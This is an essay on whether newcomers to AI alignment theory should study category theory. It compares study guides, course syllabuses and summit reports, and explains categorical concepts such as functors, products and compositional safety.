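# Whether newcomers to alignment theory should learn category theory

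## Category theory and the choice a newcomer faces

Category theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how structures relate and how those relations compose. Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane introduced it in 1945. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Theory* (1996), they wanted to clarify and compare how topologists assign groups to spaces. Logicians, computer scientists and physicists later took it up. Researchers in the newer field of applied category theory use it to model systems outside pure mathematics, and some of them now work on AI safety.

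Alignment theory is mathematical and conceptual research on how to make AI systems pursue intended goals, as distinct from experiments on existing models. Some alignment theorists use category theory heavily and others do without it. A newcomer with a few months to study has to decide whether to spend any of that time on category theory, and needs a rough idea of what the subject contains to decide sensibly.

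### The basic definitions

A category consists of objects and arrows (also called "morphisms") between them. If an arrow f runs from X to Y and an arrow g runs from Y to Z, there is a composite arrow g∘f from X to Z, which means "f, then g". Composition is associative, meaning that h∘(g∘f) equals (h∘g)∘f for any arrow h that starts at Z, so the bracketing of a chain of three arrows doesn't matter. The only other requirement is that every object has an identity arrow, and composing any arrow with an identity leaves that arrow unchanged.

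The standard example is the category of sets. Its objects are sets, its arrows are functions, and composing two functions means applying one after the other. There are nine arrows from a set of two elements to a set of three, because each of the two elements can map to any of the three.

The arrows in a category need not be functions. A preorder is a collection with a relation that is reflexive (everything stands in it to itself) and transitive, and any preorder is a category. For example, the positive whole numbers form a category with one arrow from m to n whenever m divides n. The arrows compose because divisibility is transitive (2 divides 6 and 6 divides 12, so 2 divides 12), and there are identities because every number divides itself. Drawing an arrow whenever m is less than or equal to n instead gives a different category on the same numbers. Eugenia Cheng, in the introductory chapter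 *Categories*, uses these two examples to show how a mathematician fixes the context by choosing which relationships to study.

A diagram in a category is a picture of some objects and arrows, and it commutes when any two routes with the same start and end have the same composite. *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (Fong and Spivak, 2018), a textbook of applied category theory, gives an example from a company database. One arrow, "manager", runs from Employee to Employee, and another, "works in", runs from Employee to Department. If the company requires every manager to work in the same department as the people they manage, that rule can be written as an equation between arrows, in which "manager" followed by "works in" equals "works in" alone.

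A functor is a map from one category to another that sends objects to objects and arrows to arrows, and preserves composition and identities. In the database example, the contents of the tables form a functor into the category of sets. It sends Employee to the set of people on the payroll and "manager" to the function that takes each person to their boss. Any data that form such a functor obey the department rule, because functors preserve equations between composites. The power set functor, from the category of sets to itself, sends each set to the set of all its subsets and each function f to the function that takes a subset to its image under f.

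A natural transformation from a functor F to a functor G, where both have the same source and target, supplies an arrow from F(X) to G(X) for every object X. For each arrow f from X to Y, the resulting square must commute, meaning that following the arrow from F(X) to G(X) and then G(f) gives the same result as following F(f) and then the arrow from F(Y) to G(Y). For sets, the rule that sends each element x to the subset {x} is a natural transformation from the identity functor to the power set functor, because applying f to x and then forming the subset gives {f(x)}, as does forming {x} and then taking its image under f.

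A rule that looks just as uniform can fail to be natural. One such rule sends each element x of a set to the set of all elements except x. Suppose f maps both elements of {1, 2} to a, the only element of {a}. Starting from 1, applying f and then the rule gives the empty set, but applying the rule first gives {2}, whose image under f is {a}. The results differ, so the square does not commute. Eilenberg and Mac Lane cared more about naturality than about categories; according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they called the concept of a category "essentially an auxiliary one".

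A universal property describes an object by how all other objects map to it or from it. The standard introductory example is the product of two sets X and Y, which set theorists build as the set of pairs (x, y). Category theorists define a product without using pairs, as an object P with arrows p to X and q to Y, called projections, such that for any object W with arrows u to X and v to Y there is exactly one arrow h from W to P with p∘h = u and q∘h = v. For sets, h sends w to the pair (u(w), v(w)).

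The description fixes P up to isomorphism, meaning that any two candidates have arrows between them that undo each other. Suppose P and Q both satisfy it. Then exactly one arrow from P to Q agrees with the projections, and so does exactly one from Q to P. Composing them gives an arrow from P to itself that agrees with the projections. The identity on P agrees with them too, and only one arrow can, so the composite is the identity. The same argument shows that the composite from Q to itself is the identity on Q. The proof doesn't require the objects to be sets, so it also covers products of groups, products of topological spaces, and products in the divisibility category, where the product of 12 and 18 is their greatest common divisor, 6.

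LessWrong's *Category theory*, a wiki entry on a forum where many alignment theorists publish, fairly describes a drawback of this simplicity. Category theory treats objects as having no internal structure, much as a programmer using a software interface cannot inspect the code behind it. The missing detail sometimes matters. For instance, one can add two structure-preserving maps between commutative groups, but a category alone does not specify their sum.

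A monoidal category has one more operation, which places objects and arrows side by side. In the category of sets, this operation can be the product, so running functions f and g in parallel takes a pair (s, t) to (f(s), g(t)). Parallel and sequential composition must be compatible. If f' follows f and g' follows g, then doing f beside g and then f' beside g' must equal doing the whole f chain beside the whole g chain. For example, f and f' could be chopping and frying onions, while g and g' are washing and boiling rice. *Categories for the practising physicist* (Coecke and Paquette, 2009) lists cooking among the processes that monoidal categories describe, alongside physical, biological and computational ones. *Physics, Topology, Logic and Computation* (Baez and Stay, 2009) gives a short dictionary in which an object may be a physical system, a proposition or a data type, and an arrow is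 correspondingly a process, a proof or a program.

Alignment theorists who recommend category theory usually also have string diagrams, adjunctions and lenses in mind. String diagrams use boxes and wires to represent composites in a monoidal category. Adjunctions are matched pairs of functors that go in opposite directions. Lenses are two-way processes that read a value and send back an update.

### How alignment theorists use mathematics

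Much of alignment theory starts from familiar words that nobody has properly defined. Agent foundations is the part of alignment theory that looks for correct definitions of words such as agent, goal, belief and concept. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth asks what it means for a chunk of the world to do optimisation, how an agent models a world bigger than itself, how one "points" at things, and how abstraction works.

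A small example from statistics shows what a theorist is after. Suppose someone wants to guarantee that one quantity carries no information about another, and writes this down as "their correlation is zero". Let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let Y be X squared. The correlation is exactly zero, yet anyone who knows X knows Y. Claude Shannon's mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, is zero only when the two are independent, so it rules the case out. An engineer who trained a system to drive correlation to zero could get a system that leaks everything. Theorists fear the same sort of failure for "goal" or "obeys its overseer", where the harm would be much greater. (The repair in this example came from probability, which is worth remembering when somebody argues that category theory is where good definitions come from.)

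*Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) describes the field as studying a real phenomenon almost entirely through mathematics, before anyone knows which mathematical objects are the right ones. Altair's model is computability theory. Alan Turing wanted to understand computation in general, and once he had a good definition, researchers could prove important results without checking each one against a machine. A reply under the essay disputes the parallel, arguing that computation may be unusually easy to formalise, that most elegant mathematics never applies to anything, and that only experiments can show that a definition fits. This objection counts against alignment theory done in any mathematical language, but somewhat more against a very general one, because the more things a definition covers, the less we learn from finding that it fits one of them.

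### What the newcomer has to decide

Suppose a newcomer has six months before starting research, enough to study one or two subjects properly. Category theory is one candidate. Others are probability, the usual language for belief and uncertainty; logic, which covers what formal systems can prove, including about themselves; and learning theory, which studies when a system that did well in training will do well elsewhere. The UK government's AI Security Institute recommends learning theory to alignment researchers because a model can score well on its training objective and still act unsafely in a different setting. The Institute hopes it will yield predictive indicators of failure, impossibility results and new algorithms.

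The decision therefore depends on the best alternative use of the same study time. Category theory could be deep, beautiful and useful to alignment, and a newcomer might still do better to study something else first. A little of it could also be worth learning now even if a lot would not be. Much of the argument about it misses this distinction, because "learning category theory" can mean any of three levels of investment.

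**Recognition** means knowing the vocabulary well enough to understand what an author asserts with terms like "functor" or "commuting square". It requires little background. *Introduction to Categories and Categorical Logic* (Abramsky and Tzevelekos, 2011) mainly requires familiarity with sets, relations and functions, and Fong and Spivak's intended readers include motivated high school students who have not seen calculus.

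**Use** means being able to apply one part of the subject to a problem from outside it, such as carrying out a proof by string diagram or checking that two functors form an adjunction. Reading alone does not teach this. Fong and Spivak supply about 240 exercises and compare the reader who skips them to a tourist on a bus. But a person can reach this standard in one part without learning most of the rest.

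**Research** means being able to create new category theory, including choosing the definitions. Fong and Spivak give only what they call a rough definition of a symmetric monoidal category, using the phrase "well-behaved" in place of the technical details, and more than once they refer the reader to a "friendly neighborhood category theorist" for the rest. A researcher has to be able to supply those details. Research takes taste as well as technique because, by their account, mathematicians learn which conditions are right partly from experience, by seeing which ones apply widely and compose well.

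People who seem to disagree about the prerequisites for category theory often have different levels in mind. Cheng rejects the usual view that one needs graduate-level mathematics first, and reports teaching category theory directly to students with essentially no background in pure mathematics. That is good evidence that such students can learn to recognize its ideas, and perhaps begin to use them. A professor who tells students to learn algebra and topology first may well be thinking of research, where most of the motivating examples come from those fields, so Cheng and the professor can both be right. Fong and Spivak, who wrote for beginners, say that Mac Lane's classic textbook "requires a priest to explain it".

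Recognizing category theory can be enough to propose a thesis on it, but judging whether the topic is worth a thesis takes much more knowledge. In *Papers Where CT Is Essential For Theoretical Results in AI?*, Pierre R (2025) describes approaching a professor of category theory about a master's thesis on its applications to AI. The professor asked whether category theory had been essential to any theoretical result in AI, and the student, who had "intro-level CT", was not ready to answer.

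Sorting out the levels settles only part of the dispute. One position is that a newcomer should study probability, learning theory and logic first, and learn category theory only when a particular paper or problem requires it. The opposing position is that a newcomer should study category theory early, because the central difficulty in alignment theory is a shortage of good definitions and category theory is unusually good at producing them. A summit report from the Topos Institute, a centre for applied category theory, argues along these lines that mathematicians have not yet abstracted agency, intelligence or control well.

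The two camps disagree about how many hours each level of category theory takes to learn, and what a newcomer would gain by spending those hours on another subject. They also disagree about what a theorist can do with string diagrams, adjunctions and lenses after learning them, and about the professor's question, which was whether anyone has used category theory to prove something about AI that could not be proved with other tools.

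There is at least a rough guide to which newcomers need category theory. Moby-Dick (2026), in *AI Alignment from a Category-Theoretic Point of View*, asked on a public chat server who was applying category theory to alignment. The mathematician John Baez answered that most people who combine it with AI safety are involved in Safeguarded AI. *Category Theorists in AI* (Baez, 2025) describes this as a £59 million British programme that David Dalrymple runs at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In the chat, Baez added that the programme develops ways to tell an AI precisely what to do and then check that it is doing so, which is not exactly alignment. Another participant, Jonty Male, pointed to agent foundations, where researchers increasingly borrow tools from applied category theory. A newcomer heading for Safeguarded AI and one heading for learning theory have little reason to spend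 the six months the same way.

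## The case for studying other mathematics first

Someone can admire category theory and still advise a newcomer to leave it until later, on the grounds that probability, optimisation, information theory and a few other subjects are more useful to study in the first months. John Wentworth's *Study Guide* (2021) describes these alternatives in detail and explains why a student should learn them. Wentworth works on agent foundations, and wrote the guide for students who hope to work on "technical problems we don't understand", especially agency and alignment.

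### What Wentworth recommends

Wentworth's first principle is breadth over depth. Studying any one topic has diminishing returns, because the first exposure or two introduces a student to the field's questions and tools, and after that the student at least knows what to look up. Breadth matters most for problems that nobody understands. Wentworth argues that if the tools of a problem's own field were enough, people would already understand the problem. The missing tool therefore probably has to come from another field, so it helps a theorist to have many tools to try.

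Most courses don't teach students to carry a tool from one field to another. Wentworth suggests keeping a list of 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and trying each new tool on one of them. One problem he has suggested is how to calculate the world model and preferences of an *E. coli* bacterium from a full description of its chemistry. With information theory, a student can immediately compute how much the concentration of a protein inside the cell reveals about the sugar outside it. Causal models help to distinguish a protein that merely varies with the sugar from one that makes the cell swim towards it. A student can use category theory to state a condition that a good answer should meet, a commuting square in which the cell's model changes in step with whatever it models. But writing down the square doesn't help a beginner work out which molecules to put in it.

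In the guide, Wentworth also warns against the common pitfall of being drawn into areas that "advertise extreme generality, but are rarely useful in practice", and adds that a lot of "high-level math" is like this. He doesn't name category theory, and he goes straight on to say that students should learn things with no obvious bearing on alignment, provided that those things are useful for *something*. Category theory is clearly useful in pure mathematics, so the warning alone can't settle whether newcomers should learn it. It does put the burden on advocates of a general theory to show particular uses.

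Wentworth's recommended subjects start with technical foundations, including programming, linear algebra, differential equations, convex optimisation (finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function), Bayesian probability, microeconomics and proof writing. For alignment and agency, he adds causality, information theory, machine learning, algorithms, game theory, control theory, dynamical systems and statistical mechanics, with biology and economics as sources of data about real agents. Category theory is on neither list, nor is it on his supplementary list of subjects that he has found useful elsewhere but less so for alignment, such as quantum mechanics and electronic circuits.

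Wentworth often justifies a subject by what he has done with it. He had last used linear algebra the day before writing, to turn a question about abstraction into an eigenproblem (finding the directions that a matrix only stretches). Learning differential equations took him from knowing how to model a few things to knowing, at least in principle, how to model most things. He describes causal models as the main "language" for turning intuitions about the world into probabilistic models. A newcomer could reasonably ask people who recommend category theory to justify it in the same way.

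Wentworth's own research gives some idea of what can be done with the listed subjects. Part of it concerns when different agents that model the same world will arrive at the same concepts, and its central definition, the natural latent, needs only probability. An example is the unknown bias of a coin that is flipped in two long runs. Anyone who knows the bias learns nothing about the second run from the first, so the bias mediates between the runs. Anyone who sees either run alone can estimate the bias closely, so the information is redundant. A variable that meets both conditions, at least approximately, is a natural latent. Iliad, an organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, teaches the idea in its 2026 course for people with strong mathematical backgrounds, in a module that also covers theorems on when one agent's concepts translate into another's. Advocates of category theory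 say the field lacks definitions of this sort, but this one came from conditional independence.

### Learning on demand

Near the end of the *Study Guide*, Wentworth mentions that he studied most of the subjects on his list because they were relevant to a problem that interested him. This is close to learning on demand, which means studying mathematics only when a paper or problem requires it. Its advocates sometimes call it lazy learning, after the programming technique in which a computer calculates a value only when it is needed.

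Advocates of studying other mathematics first point out that becoming proficient in the foundations of mathematics takes years. Category theory, set theory, type theory and differential geometry might all prove useful, but nobody has time to learn them all, so newcomers should ask which subject would be most useful to learn next. People who start by reading research papers get a rough answer as they go, because they meet each kind of mathematics about as often as the field uses it. They also tend to be more motivated, since they know what the mathematics is for.

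Advocates usually make an exception for proof. A theorist can look up the definition of a functor in an afternoon, but learning to write correct proofs and spot gaps in other people's takes longer. The skill also carries over from one branch of mathematics to another. Some people would therefore worry about a newcomer who had never written proofs beyond school geometry, but not about one who knew no category theory and little linear algebra. Wentworth agrees that alignment theorists have to be comfortable with proofs, but he would rather they learned the skill outside a first course in analysis, the rigorous version of calculus. He considers such a course mostly useless in practice apart from the proofs. Category theory exercises also train proof, but so do probability exercises, which teach the student probability as well.

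People who learn mathematics on demand have to recognize when they need it. A reader who sees the word "adjunction" in a paper knows what to look up, but a theorist working on a new problem who has never met the idea will probably not notice that two constructions form an adjunction. Learning on demand therefore works best where other people have already found the right mathematics, and in agent foundations they often haven't.

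Wentworth's breadth principle partly solves this problem, because one or two exposures to a subject are often enough to recognize where it might apply. By that reasoning, category theory deserves a first exposure like any other subject, and Wentworth had already written a short introduction that provides one. It covers only categories, functors and natural transformations, treats arrows as paths in a graph, and uses examples such as flights between airports. The most relevant example for alignment is a pot of water. A physicist can model the water molecule by molecule, or more coarsely by the temperature and velocity in each small region. Modelling the stirring in detail and then summarising the result should give the same answer as summarising first and then modelling the stirring coarsely. The summary is then a natural transformation, which gives a neat way to define a faithful simplification.

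Wentworth knew of category theory when he left it out of the study guide, and he expected applied category theory to become a field in its own right. But when a reader asked what it offered for such problems that graph theory didn't, he replied that he had yet to see a really compelling answer. He thought category theory had many definitions and did little with them, although he was still new to it and remained hopeful. He also complained that most of the applications he had read expressed something in the language of category theory and then stopped.

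### Whether algebra and topology have to come first

Even a first exposure to category theory could take years if newcomers need to learn other mathematics first. Alignment researchers argued about this in the comments on Nate Soares's *Book Review* (So8res, 2013). Soares had worked through Benjamin Pierce's *Basic Category Theory for Computer Scientists*, a textbook of about 80 pages on the course list of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation.

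The commenter Risto_Saarelma quoted advice from a mathematics question-and-answer site to wait to learn category theory until one has taken at least one course each in group theory, linear algebra and topology. Saarelma also quoted a former student whose topology professor refused to define "functor" because the class should use some functors first. The student thought this was stupid at the time but later came to agree.

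Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, objected that textbooks contain examples. Another commenter, IainM, answered that the textbooks don't teach the background needed to understand those examples. IainM cited a standard example of a category with no faithful representation as sets and functions. Its objects are topological spaces, and each arrow is a class of continuous maps that can be deformed into each other. That description conveys very little to someone who has never studied topology, and a category theory textbook won't teach the subject. Yudkowsky thought that a good example uses diagrams to show the reader what it describes, so the reader doesn't need a topology course.

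Tyrrell_McAllister took a position in between, arguing that many textbook examples assume abstract algebra but every textbook also has some that require only knowing what sets and functions are. One of these is a group, considered as a category with a single object in which every arrow has an inverse. The rotations of a square by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form such a category, which a reader can check by turning a square piece of paper. The square is the only object, the rotations are the four arrows, composing two arrows means doing one rotation after the other, and the rotation by 0 degrees is the identity.

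But Saarelma had looked at many of the diagrams and still had "basically no idea what CT brings to the table". Category theory may unify formal proofs, topology and quantum mechanics, but Saarelma couldn't do any of the three by hand and so had no use for their unification. This seems to me the real difficulty, and McAllister's examples don't remove it, because a beginner can verify that rotations form a category without seeing why that is useful.

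In *The Joy of Abstraction*, Eugenia Cheng pictures mathematics as a web of connected ideas with many routes through it, rather than a row of ever taller hurdles with category theory at the end. She took the traditional route and reports that her earlier courses didn't help her with category theory, though category theory later helped her understand them. She has since taught abstract mathematics for several years to students at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago. Many of them think they are bad at mathematics because they can't do mental arithmetic or solve equations, but she finds that they struggle much less with higher-dimensional spaces and the structures of category theory. Her examples include family relationships, train journeys, and freezing and thawing food.

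Cheng accepts that some people need to build up from concrete examples, and claims only that not everyone does. That is enough to refute a strict rule that algebra and topology must come first. It is weaker evidence about alignment theorists, because her book aims mainly at what she calls "receptive" mathematics, which is close to recognition and doesn't require any exercises. A theorist who wants to use category theory needs more than that. She also describes a "huge step up" to Mac Lane's graduate textbook, a step that even highly motivated people failed to make.

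The motivating examples don't have to come from algebra or topology, however. Soares found category theory easier because he already knew some type theory and had used functors in Haskell, a programming language, and he advised programmers to learn a language of that sort first. Probability could provide such examples for an alignment theorist, since random processes also compose. This strengthens the case for studying other subjects first, because studying probability would make category theory easier later. Algebra and topology are harder to justify as preparation. In the discussion under his guide, Wentworth named analysis, abstract algebra and topology as exactly the sort of prerequisites he recommends skipping, and a newcomer who took them only to reach category theory would be studying three extra subjects.

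### Experts who do not see the point

Some people with the background to learn category theory still don't see the point of it. In his public notes on the subject, *Category Theory* (2026), the statistician Cosma Shalizi writes that he has resisted learning it since the mid-1990s. He knows what a category is and has solved basic textbook exercises, but writes, "I just don't get the point". He has read about half of a mathematical physics textbook by Robert Geroch. He enjoyed the parts that explain actual mathematical tools, but retained nothing from the passages showing that some collection of things forms a category.

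Shalizi's difficulty can't be a lack of examples, as Saarelma's might have been. His note suggests that an expert in probability can do without category theory and not miss it, but he claims only that he hasn't found a use for it. His reading list includes a categorical treatment of conditional independence by Tobias Fritz and a paper on causal inference with string diagrams. Both are close to his own field, and he lists both as still to read. His note would be stronger evidence against category theory if he had read them and still found no use for it.

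In *Category theory for data science* (2019), the applied mathematician John D. Cook calls himself "cautiously optimistic" about applications of category theory but sceptical of most claims to have found useful ones. He repeats a joke from Colin McLarty, in which Jean-Pierre Serre created some concise and elegant tools that Alexander Grothendieck and his coworkers then "simplified" into thousands of pages of category theory. Cook grants that Grothendieck put the new versions to good use, but worries that most people would have a better chance of using Serre's. Newcomers to alignment are in much the same position, since a more general tool is worth its extra difficulty only to someone who will use the generality.

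### How much an omission proves

Wentworth's list shows that a person can do good work in agent foundations without making category theory part of the core curriculum, but not that category theory is useless. Wentworth warns that alignment researchers give "wildly different recommendations", usually based on the paths they happened to take, and that his guide largely reflects his own path. He also tells students that each subject on it adds something but none is compulsory.

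If absence from the guide counted against category theory, it would also count against two of its main rivals. The guide has no entry for learning theory, which the UK's AI Security Institute recommends to alignment researchers, and the closest it comes to a logic course is *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a popular book about self-reference. When a commenter pointed out that algorithmic information theory was missing, the reply was that Wentworth had read the standard textbook early on and completely forgotten about it.

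Recent courses are somewhat better evidence, because several people had to agree on what to include. About 20 people contributed to Iliad's materials, which list deep learning, linear algebra, calculus, probability and statistics, information theory and some theoretical computer science as technical prerequisites. A prospective student who had taken calculus and probability, and taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis, asked whether that was enough. Iliad answered that it probably would have been for the April 2026 cohort. The Fields Institute's *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course* on mathematics for AI safety, scheduled in Toronto for September to December 2026, draws on statistics and probability, learning theory, geometry, optimisation, game theory and logic. Neither course lists category theory, although both cover agency. The two are not wholly independent, since the Toronto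 course recommends Iliad's curriculum as reading. Gergely and Kōshin's *Announcement* likewise introduces "mathematical AI alignment" through classical learning theory.

These syllabuses are decent evidence of what a newcomer needs in the first few months, but poor evidence of what a specialist needs after two years, and one specialist's list includes category theory. Vanessa Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* is for people who want to understand or contribute to her research programme, an attempt to build a theory of alignment on learning theory. Mac Lane's textbook is the last of eight books of general background, after works on probability, information theory and game theory, though Kosoy doesn't say the list is ordered by importance. She recommends selected parts of the textbook, including the chapters on universal properties and adjunctions. She keeps the list more or less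 up to date and uses it with the researchers she mentors, so category theory has a place even in an agenda based on a different branch of mathematics.

One reader returned to Wentworth's guide four years later, having studied roughly what it recommends. They called it a nearly exhaustive list of the most useful material, except that they had also found category theory "extremely useful" as a modelling tool. This reader had learned the linear algebra and applied mathematics as well, so their experience doesn't support skipping those subjects and starting with category theory.

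## The case for studying category theory early

Learning mathematics on demand works only if researchers notice when they need it. Advocates of studying category theory early argue that it helps researchers notice, for example, that two problems share a form or that a definition depends on irrelevant details. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had put category theory on its course list by January 2013, hoping it would help researchers borrow tools from other fields.

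### MIRI's recommendation

Louie Helm's *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* covered 22 subjects for people who wanted to work on "Friendly AI", as MIRI then called its goal. Category theory came last, after subjects such as logic, probability and machine learning. Helm described it as a precise way to check whether structures from one branch of mathematics reappear in another, and thought it might supply tools for "dilemmas in self-reference, truth, and consistency".

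These dilemmas mattered to MIRI because it expected advanced AI systems to modify themselves. Suppose an AI will replace itself with a new version only after proving that the new version's reasoning is sound. If the new version uses the same axioms, the AI has to prove that its own axioms are sound, and therefore consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

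In 1969 William Lawvere used category theory to show that several famous theorems about self-reference have the same proof. In the simplest version, each element of a set A names a function from A to another set B. Suppose every function from A to B has a name. For any function f from B to itself, define g(a) as the result of applying the function named a to a, then applying f. By assumption g has a name, say n, so g(n) equals f(g(n)), which means f leaves g(n) unchanged. But if B contains only "true" and "false" and f swaps them, f leaves nothing unchanged. Some functions from A to B must then lack names, however large A is.

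That is Georg Cantor's theorem that every set has more subsets than elements. Lawvere stated the argument for arrows in a category, and his version also covers Gödel's incompleteness theorem and Alfred Tarski's theorem that a language rich enough for arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. Someone who knows the pattern can recognize the same obstacle in a new setting, which is what Helm hoped for. But the pattern doesn't show how to get around it, and the version above needs only sets and functions.

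Nate Soares later credited Helm's list with starting him on the path to becoming a MIRI researcher. He reviewed Pierce's textbook in 2013. Its first chapter builds up from categories to products and more general constructions, the second covers functors, natural transformations and adjunctions, and the third describes four applications, all to programming languages. Soares got most of the benefit from the exercises, and compared reading mathematics without doing any to writing code and never running it. The first five exercises corrected several of his misconceptions and took theorems from "opaque abstract nonsense" to "vaguely intuitive".

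He thought whether others should learn category theory depended on their goals. It had been worth it for him, but he described himself as someone who delights in clean abstractions. He expected it to help people interested in mathematics, programming or physics, and advised everyone else to start elsewhere. The review gives no example of category theory helping him with an alignment problem. When a commenter asked what the book had to do with Friendly AI, the reply just quoted Helm's list.

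Soares replaced that list the following year with his own in *MIRI Research Guide* (2014). He explained that Helm had included subjects that seemed useful or somewhat relevant, whereas his core list contained only what people needed to understand MIRI's current research. He moved category theory to a section called "Other tools", but linear algebra went there too, so the move hardly suggests that he thought the subject useless. In 2019 Soares's *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, the version on MIRI's website, added advice from Scott Garrabrant, another MIRI researcher, who had found the introductory class in every subfield of mathematics helpful and the later classes much less so. Like Wentworth's breadth principle, that advice supports a first course in category theory but not much more.

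### The 2021 summit

In May 2021, researchers from MIRI and the Topos Institute held a three-week online summit for applied category theorists and people in AI safety. Topos Institute's *Finding the Right Abstractions* (2021) described a "hammer and nail situation" in which applied category theorists had tools for building abstractions, and many people in AI safety wanted better abstractions of intelligence, agency and optimisation. The organisers, David Spivak, Andrew Critch and Garrabrant, wanted each group to learn how the other thought about existential risk and human flourishing, and to find joint projects.

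Hirsh's *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary* describes 14 talks, about half of which relied on category theory. John Baez presented monoidal categories as a common framework for open systems, which exchange inputs and outputs with their surroundings. Sophie Libkind compared two ways of joining systems that change over time, either by wiring one system's outputs to another's inputs or by letting them share a resource. She conjectured that a "thing" is a system that mostly interacts through inputs and outputs. David Jaz Myers, Evan Patterson, Valeria de Paiva, Toby St. Clere Smithe and Stuart Armstrong also gave talks that relied on category theory.

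Spivak's talk was mostly informal, and Garrabrant's main definition needs only sets. The other five speakers seem not to have used category theory. John Wentworth defined abstraction using probabilistic models, Alexander Oldenziel spoke about the geometry of statistical learning, and Critch, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Kristjan Korjus discussed coordination, truthful AI and automated contract negotiation. Of the seven who relied on categories, only Armstrong came from AI safety. The programme is therefore better evidence that category theorists wanted to work on alignment than that alignment theorists needed category theory.

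Hirsh, a category theorist who recorded the event, noticed a pattern in the conversations. A safety researcher would pose a problem, and someone else, often a category theorist, would question its central concept instead of trying to solve it. When one person wanted to control AI to reduce existential risk, someone responded by asking whether a thermostat controls the temperature of a room or the temperature controls the thermostat. Hirsh sympathised with the category theorists but could see why this was frustrating. In most of the conversations, Hirsh did not hear them go on to offer tools for the original problem.

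Hirsh defends the category theorists by arguing that mathematicians have often made progress by questioning a concept in this way. Early set theorists assumed that any description defines a set, which led to Russell's paradox: the set of all sets that don't contain themselves would have to both contain itself and not contain itself. Later set theorists dropped the assumption and listed the permitted ways to build new sets from old ones. Perhaps "control" and "intelligence" need the same treatment. But the set theorists also supplied new rules, and a question about thermostats is only a start. Hirsh proposed a second summit, "Testing the Right Abstractions", where people from both fields would find out whether any of the abstractions worked.

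The later collaborations on record are mostly among the category theorists. Myers, Libkind and Spivak worked together on a project for Safeguarded AI, according to *Category Theorists in AI*. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, had taken part in a recorded discussion of AI safety for the summit. Smithe attended a workshop that Libkind and Spivak ran at the Topos Institute on active inference, a theory of perception and action. These people might well have worked together without the summit, and neither the project nor the workshop was a joint effort with MIRI.

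### Composition

People who recommend category theory for alignment often start from the fact that AI systems have parts. A company may run a team of agents, each calling other models and ordinary software. Nobody can check such a system in every situation, so it would help to check the parts and deduce that the whole is safe. Category theory is largely the study of how things compose, so it seems a natural fit. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists methods for building systems from smaller verified components among its research directions. Baez, in *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025), gives a related reason for using category theory in the Safeguarded AI programme, which is that software based on general abstract mathematics is more flexible and easier to verify.

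This can work for ordinary programs. Suppose one program sorts any list of names alphabetically, and another finds a name quickly as long as its input is alphabetical. The first program's output is always valid input for the second, so anyone who has verified both can conclude that they work in sequence. C.B. Aberlé developed a general framework for such reasoning, which appears in ACT 2026's *Accepted papers and talks* (2026), the programme of an applied category theory conference. In this framework, proofs about programs combine in the same way as the programs themselves. Aberlé checked the whole framework in Agda, a language for computer-checked proofs.

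Safety is harder, because two safe agents can make an unsafe pair. If one agent can read a company's confidential files but can't send messages outside, and another can send messages but can't read the files, neither can leak the files alone, but together they can. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that this can happen whenever a forbidden capability requires two others jointly, and its deliberately minimal counterexample uses only three capabilities. The paper stresses that developers therefore can't establish that a system is safe just by validating each component.

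Verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe" on the parts of a system don't determine the verdict on the whole, but a theorist can restore composition by recording the set of capabilities that each agent can reach instead. To find what a pair can reach, the theorist merges the two sets and keeps adding whatever the capabilities jointly make possible until nothing new appears. In the example, {read} and {send} combine to give {read, send, leak}. The capability sets of the parts are therefore enough to determine the capability set of the whole.

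Category theorists are familiar with cases in which joining two systems produces something that neither had. Fong and Spivak open their textbook with such cases, which they call generative effects. A trained category theorist would probably ask early on whether safety is a property that composes, which is a real advantage. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) combines safety-style certificates for two subagents into one for the composite only when certain conditions hold. Most of the remaining work is showing that real agents meet those conditions.

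Category theory may not help much with that work. Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that no algorithm can decide in general whether an agent that combines a language model with a computer will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. Limiting the agent's memory and running time makes the question decidable but still intractable. These results concern agents in general, so developers might still be able to verify agents they deliberately keep simple. Guarantees about AI components are also likely to be probabilistic. If each of 100 components works 99% of the time, independently of the others, they all work at once only about 37% of the time. A newcomer needs probability to calculate that, and needs only sets to follow the example of the leaked files.

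### Finding definitions

A more ambitious argument is that category theory trains people to produce the definitions that agent foundations lacks. Category theorists constantly ask which features of an object matter and which are accidents of its construction. For example, they define a product by its maps to and from other objects rather than as a set of pairs. A person who wants to define an agent faces a similar question, since a bacterium and a company might both be agents despite being made of very different things.

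Spivak's summit slides, *Cultivating Strategies* (2021), show this habit. He says that good abstractions "carry little content but hold a lot of structure", and objects to defining agents as utility maximisers. A utility function assigns a number to each possibility, so it presupposes a space of possibilities, and Spivak asks where that space comes from. A person's sense of what is possible develops through years of interaction with parents, neighbours and the wider world, and a theory that starts from the finished space leaves this process out. He would rather start with open systems, which have a visible interface and hidden internal states, and whose connections can change as they interact.

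This is a good question to ask about utility functions. But Spivak's replacement was the idea that agents cultivate strategies, and he admitted that he would be done if he knew what this meant mathematically. He is an expert in category theory, and at that point it had given him a criticism and some promising materials but no definition.

Garrabrant's finite factored sets are a stronger reason to learn category theory early. A partition divides a set into parts that don't overlap, so the set is the sum of its parts. In category theory, reversing the arrows in the definition of a product gives the definition of a sum. Garrabrant's factorisations are the counterpart of partitions under this reversal, and describe a set as a product. For example, flipping a penny and a dime has four possible outcomes. The penny's result divides them into two pairs, and so does the dime's. Any pair from the first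 division shares exactly one outcome with any pair from the second, so the two divisions factorise the set. Dividing the outcomes by the penny's result and by whether the coins match also factorises the set.

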